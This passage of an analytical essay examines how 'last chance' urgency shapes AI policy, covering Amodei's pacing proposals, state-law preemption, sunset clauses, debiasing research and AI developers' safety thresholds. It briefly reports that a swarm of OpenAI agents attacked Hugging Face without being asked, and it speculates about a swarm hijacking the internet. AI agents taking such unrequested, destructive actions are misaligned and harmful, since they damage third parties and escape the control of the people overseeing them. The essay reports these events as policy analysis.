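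Those restrictions plausibly have an innocent purpose, since models that are very good at hacking are dangerous if misused. As with emergency powers, whether the new authority stays within that purpose depends on who can review it and end it. Amodei recognized this problem when he proposed letting the government block a model's release. He would limit the power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add protection against political favoritism.

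### The race as an argument against regulation

Governments can also give up options by promising not to regulate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries.

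Abiri calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, getting ahead a month sooner helps national security more than oversight could by reducing risks. He finds it in companies as well as governments. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

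Giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and the country is safer overall without those rules. Abiri disputes all three. He is most persuasive about the first, given how quickly Chinese developers have caught up. On the second, he argues that good rules can help innovation, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. A mandatory wait before using a new AI model is a very different burden from a limit on exhaust fumes.

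The moratorium looks like a good example of neglected option value. It would have stopped states from responding to new dangers for ten years, even though nobody could say what AI would be able to do in two. Congress could have repealed it, but only by passing another law. A state can usually amend or repeal its own bad AI law, and other states can learn from the mistake.

Opponents of early regulation have a better argument, also based on option value. Fifty states' rules may conflict, and legislators who act before they understand a technology may require the wrong things. Amodei says Anthropic favored transparency rules over detailed requirements in 2023 and 2024 partly for this reason. But this argument supports gathering information and deciding later, while a ten-year ban on state rules would have postponed the decision regardless of what people learned.

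Commercial interest may explain part of the enthusiasm for blocking state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework for federal regulation covered preemption, the overriding of state law, in far more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws would write such a framework, but an honest drafter might too, because lawyers know how to override state law, while the science of testing frontier models is not yet mature.

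### From rejecting a pause to pacing

Amodei's position changed a good deal in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the idea of a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which an open letter called for in March 2023, "made little sense back then", because people would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying the risks of advanced AI on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

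This matches the theory of option value, in which a delay is worth little if nobody learns anything. But a pause in 2023 could have allowed other work besides studying models. For example, governments could have worked on ways to verify an agreement, which were still missing three years later. The passage is also Amodei's recollection from 2026, so it is weaker evidence of his reasoning in 2023 than a document from the time would be.

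In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei still considered it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. In June he wrote that Anthropic had so far favored policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, but that the risks were now clear enough to justify binding tests like those aircraft undergo.

On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and quotes an estimate that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's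 staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

The letter is the clearest case in the record of people responding to urgency by trying to keep options open. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, supports the letter with his own last-chance argument, that it will be too late to prepare once a slowdown is needed. His argument is easier to defend than most of this kind, because little is lost by preparing if the danger never comes. Soares thought the signers were far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

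In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for companies to slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

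He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

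Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main proposal, a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before anyone may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen this period. For now, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

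Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, calculates that 14-day waits would achieve little. If AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of models, six waits add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. So the legislation might provide the time Amodei says is needed, but Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would not. Even the longer figure is generous, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but companies could keep working with their older models.

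It is hard to say that Amodei's proposals neglect option value, since their purpose is to gain time for learning. He still thinks stopping is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That premise leads him to reject a long halt but is compatible with delays of a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. If that claim is wrong, Amodei has ruled out the safest option too early.

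### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to design the rules. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have influence because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic's invitation, for much less than its staff earn, may hope to get a job there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

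Amodei has partly answered this. In September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and his November outline would put that and the other rules into law. But a company that writes the first draft of a law can influence what legislators consider normal, even if it has good intentions.

Others say that companies and governments must act together because legislatures are too slow. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. It described such coordinated efforts as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This applies last-chance framing to the remedy, and it could lead people to accept a weak agreement between companies because it is the only one available. The letter adds that such an agreement shouldn't replace government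 action.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, objects to the regulation itself. He told CBS News in September that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He considers the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits, while businesses that adapt many small models cannot.

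How well the charge fits depends on the rule. Audits and risk reports favor large companies if they apply to everyone. Amodei's June proposal would require tests only for models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers as long as the law didn't count every adapted version of a large model. The waiting period would mainly burden the company that had just moved ahead and give its rivals time to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to invent that rule, though it might accept it to look responsible.

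### Why documents can't isolate the framing

An official who believes time to act is running out might write the same sentences as one who wants a larger budget. The table gives four plausible explanations for three of the decisions above.

| Decision | Last-chance framing | Interests | Ideology | Sound evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a rival to Google (2015) | Somebody will build AGI anyway | Founders gain influence | Start-ups can serve the world | DeepMind was well ahead |
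| Support a ban on state rules (2025) | The race leaves no time | Companies avoid costs | Government should do less | State rules can conflict |
| Call for slower progress (2026) | AI may soon escape control | A leader helps write the rules | Democracies should lead | AI is speeding up AI research |

When all four explanations predict the same document, reading it more closely won't show which one is right. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. Anthropic delayed a training run and paused the general release of new frontier models in the same months that it went public. A company that only wanted attention could have published an essay and carried on as before. But a short delay is a smaller sacrifice for a company that is ahead than for its rivals, and The Straits Times points out that choosing 14 days instead of 60 to 90 suggests commercial pressure still matters.

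The timing doesn't show which explanation is right either. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down between January and September 2026, while the evidence of danger was growing. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and the Hugging Face attack came in July. Over the same period, Anthropic also took the commercial lead and prepared its share offering. The evidence of danger, Anthropic's commercial interests, or both could explain the change. But many other people have a financial interest in AI not slowing down, because about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about it, according to Axios.

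The documents are even weaker evidence about the people who read them. Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow it down but made governments and investors want it more. OpenAI's origin fits his account, since Altman planned to build AI after starting from the premise that it couldn't be stopped. But officials may also have wanted AI simply because it had become useful, and no archive can show what they would have done without the warnings.

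### Experiments on how people hear AI claims

Only random assignment can separate the effect of a phrase from other influences. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close to testing last-chance framing this way in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Some people read that the United States had to keep its lead over China in AI, others read about the dangers of an arms race or about humanity's common interests, and a control group read none of these messages. The messages did little to change support for military AI or for cooperation with China. People who read about the dangers favored cooperation more than military investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. No group read that this was the last chance to act, and a short text about a remote subject in 2018 is a weak test of how an official would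 react to a classified briefing now.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The experiment did not vary urgency, so it measured what people want when nobody tells them that time is short. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings about AI risk did not significantly change the views of AI experts, but with only about a hundred participants, the survey could easily have missed a small effect.

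The wording of a question can strongly affect expert forecasts of AI timelines. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which some machine learning researchers estimated the probability of human-level AI by given years, while others estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. The second group's timelines were 57% shorter. Someone citing expert forecasts to argue that a window is closing could therefore get a much earlier date by choosing the second kind of question.

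No published experiment on AI policy appears to test the earlier example of two officials with the same file. A decisive experiment would give everyone the same estimate that the option will disappear, say 40% within two years, so that the words "last chance" add no information. Half the files would propose building first and half would propose halting, because the framing might make people favor whichever plan it accompanies. Acting at once would be the better choice in half of the files, because otherwise the researchers could mistake a justified response to urgency for a bias.

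They would then ask how likely the plan is to succeed, how much authority one body should have and for how long, and how much participants would pay for a study that delayed the decision. If estimates of success typically vary by about 25 percentage points from person to person, detecting an average shift of 5 points takes roughly 390 people who get the last-chance claim and 390 who don't. Testing whether a shift of that size differs between the two remedies would take about four times as many people, or some 3,100 in all. The smaller study is realistic with officials, since Friedman surveyed more than twice as many as it requires, but the larger one would probably also need legislative staff, employees of AI companies or the public.

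## What reduces the distortion without missing a real deadline?

Officials will have to make decisions about AI before anyone runs that experiment. Telling them all to slow down would prevent some mistakes, but it would also make them miss any real deadline. More specific remedies exist for each judgment that a last-chance claim can distort. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on last-chance claims about AI, so the evidence comes from other kinds of decisions.

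### Writing down the deadline

"The window is closing" can't turn out to be wrong, because it has no date. A checkable claim specifies what will disappear, by when, and with what probability. For example, an official might give a 40% chance that a Chinese model will beat every American one on an agreed set of tests by the end of 2028.

The official should also write down in advance what evidence would change the estimate. Suppose China is 60% likely to start concentrating its chips in a national project within six months if the claim is true, and 20% likely if it is false. An estimate of 40% is the same as odds of 2 to 3. Seeing the concentration would triple those odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Not seeing it by then would halve them to 1 to 3, or 25%.

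Deadlines and confidence are more useful when stated in numbers than in words, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows. In February the company set a target of 1 January 2027 for an internal method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program. It finished in October, so anyone can see that it was early. But nobody can score its forecast, because it expressed "moderate confidence" instead of giving a probability.

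A number can also make a guess look like a measurement. Officials can guard against this by giving a range and checking whether the decision changes within it. If waiting is better whenever the closing probability is below 67%, a range of 30–60% is precise enough, but a range of 50–80% is not.

### Testing confidence in the plan

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. The students tended to find the study that supported their view more convincing. This bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. Asking them to be as objective as possible did not help. An official impressed by a successful trial of an AI program could ask whether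 they would have trusted a trial of the same design as much if it had failed.

The technique can backfire if people overdo it. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who listed two. Thinking of ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

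The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has failed and write down why. Supporters often cite a 1989 experiment in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The experiment did not measure whether the reasons were right, so it does not support the common claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the real reasons for future outcomes. In a later experiment, 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence more than listing pros and cons did. Nobody carried out the plan, so we don't know whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem that covers only the proposed plan will favor delay, so teams should do a second one in which they imagine that they waited and regretted it.

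Forecasting training has the strongest evidence, because researchers checked the forecasts against what happened. In the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a course of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. The course improved Brier scores by about 6–11% over the four years. The two-minute lesson for defense officials had an effect near the bottom of that range.

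Most of the tournament's questions had clear answers within a year or so. The training should therefore help people more to predict whether China will catch up by a given date than to judge whether a one-year lead would let a country dominate its rivals, which nobody may ever be able to check.

### Making disagreement real

*Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) describes an experiment in which 135 three-person groups each chose among four job candidates. The members of a group had different information, and they could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at first did better, even when none of them had preferred the best candidate.

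An assigned devil's advocate is a weak substitute for a real dissenter. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people produced more and better solutions after hearing someone who sincerely held a minority view than after hearing any of three versions of a devil's advocate. An earlier study found that devil's advocates mostly led people to think of more support for their original position. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

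George Ball sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but Lyndon Johnson's other advisers called him the devil's advocate. The label made his dissent look like a role, so his objections were easier to hear and then ignore.

An assigned critic can still be better than none. In a 1986 experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. Criticism also takes time. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, a debate between two opposing plans, in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

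In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system called multiple advocacy, in which officials who really disagree argue for their policies before the president. A neutral manager makes sure that each has enough information, staff and access. George based the idea on case studies of American foreign policy, so the evidence for it is weaker than for forecasting training. He warned that it requires enough time for debate. Governments can sometimes create that time, as Kennedy did by keeping the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret and nuclear planners did by building forces that could survive an attack. But people who benefit from inaction can prolong a debate indefinitely, so the manager should set a decision date before the arguments begin.

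### Committing in stages

When an action is hard to reverse, a government can often start with the steps that are reversible, such as making the 1976 swine flu vaccine without yet giving it to anyone. A government worried about AI could pay for ways to verify compliance with a treaty before deciding whether to sign one. But each stage can create jobs and expectations that make the next one harder to refuse. The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose was gone, so a government would do well to write down, before each stage, what result would end the program.

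A government or company can also decide in advance to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, so that no one has to predict when the danger will arrive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these "if-then commitments" are a key part of AI developers' safety frameworks. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, then its developer will add stronger security and monitoring.

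The threshold for acting has to be low enough to leave time to respond. If a dangerous ability doubles every three months and the safeguards take six months to build, a company has to start building them when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level, because waiting for the dangerous level itself would make them six months late.

### What AI developers did with their thresholds

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. Anthropic's framework implied that the company would pause if it could not make its next models safe enough. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version dropped this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and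 a list of nonbinding safety goals. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, though this does not oblige it to do so.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish, so the results come after the decision.

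Competition mattered too. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also acknowledged a perverse incentive not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could mean a costly pause.

Williams and Freund came to think that admitting these limits was better than keeping a promise the company would not honor. They also point out that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. But dropping the promise removed a signal that might have prompted governments to act, and it shows how a race can undo a commitment just when the commitment starts to matter.

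OpenAI's framework led the company to pause some work in 2026. The framework rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that further tests had confirmed the rating, and that the large run had restarted on 28 August under new rules.

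OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, which avoided the delay of proving it first. Such a rule will cause some false alarms, though this was not one. The threshold was not the only reason for the two-week pause, which followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to release the model.

OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that rewrites its rules just as its models reach the highest threshold is choosing its obligations after seeing how they would restrict it, even though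 updating old rules may be sensible.

To get earlier warnings, Google has added tracked levels below its main thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for models that pursue the wrong goals (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). This addresses the problem of thresholds set too late, but Google still decides whether a model has reached them.

### Do sunset clauses end powers?

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Some powers end this way, including most of the temporary parts of Britain's Coronavirus Act, but others survive for decades. In 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, Parliament passed a temporary terrorism law that would lapse after six months unless renewed. Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century and then passed a permanent law in 2000. In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions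 of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, which lapsed in 2020 when politicians could not agree on another renewal.

There are few systematic comparisons of sunset provisions, as Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) complained in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. The best recent one, *An Iridescent Sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025), compared American states from 1963 to 2022 and found the most consistent benefits when whole agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Expiry dates for regulations helped only if legislators actually reviewed each rule and it lapsed when they did nothing; otherwise the dates became symbolic. Closing a licensing board is very different from ending an emergency power, but WFD, a British body that works with parliaments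 abroad, also considers reviews central to whether sunset clauses in emergency laws work.

Each expiry date creates a new deadline. Supporters of a power can say that it is about to expire and leave the country exposed, while companies that dislike a useful rule need only block its renewal to end it. Holding the review several months before the expiry date would weaken both tactics.

### A decision worked through

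Suppose Congress is considering the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposed for much more capable models. Supporters say this is the last chance because AI research will soon move too fast for a new law to take effect in time. Legislators could use the following procedure.

1. Write down the closing claim. Analysts put the chance that a law passed a year from now would come too late at 30–50%. They agree to raise this if outside measurements show AI speeding up research much more than it did in November 2026.
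2. Ask other people, who have not seen that estimate, whether the waiting period would work. They do one premortem in which Congress passed the law and it failed, perhaps because companies simply used slightly older models, and another in which Congress waited too long.
3. Hear people who sincerely disagree, such as Häggström, who wants development to stop, and Sacks, who suspects regulatory capture. Set the date of the vote first.
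4. Compare acting permanently, waiting, and acting temporarily.
5. Decide who will judge the results and what happens if they are unclear.

For the fourth step, suppose the law is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 60. A permanent law is then worth 50 − 30 = 20. Suppose also that a fifth of the gain or loss comes in the first year, and that by the end of that year everyone will know whether the law works. If Congress waits until then, it can still gain 80 if the law would work and can still be passed. Waiting is therefore worth 40(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the law can no longer be passed.

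A law that expires after a year has an expected value of 10 − 6 = 4 in that year. Renewing it if it works adds 0.5 × 80 = 40. But Congress might also renew a law that fails, which would lose another 48. If Congress renews a failed law with probability *r*, the temporary law is worth 44 − 24*r*.

| Option | Value if *q* is 30% | Value if *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent law now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait a year | 28 | 20 |
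| Temporary law, *r* = 50% | 32 | 32 |
| Temporary law, *r* = 75% | 26 | 26 |

The temporary law is the best choice across the whole range of *q* if *r* is below two-thirds. Legislators would therefore gain more from making the expiry credible than from arguing about whether *q* is 35% or 45%. They could do this by requiring a public review after nine months and a recorded vote on renewal.

The gains and losses are guesses, and interested parties will supply many of the figures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial". A company has reason to describe its own sacrifices that way. Congress could ask Anthropic to publish what its staff learn during its voluntary 14-day waits, and could have embedded evaluators check the account. If two weeks of testing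 regularly uncover serious problems, that strengthens the case for a longer wait. Should the tests uncover nothing, Congress should find out whether the models were safe or the tests were too short before it lets the law expire.
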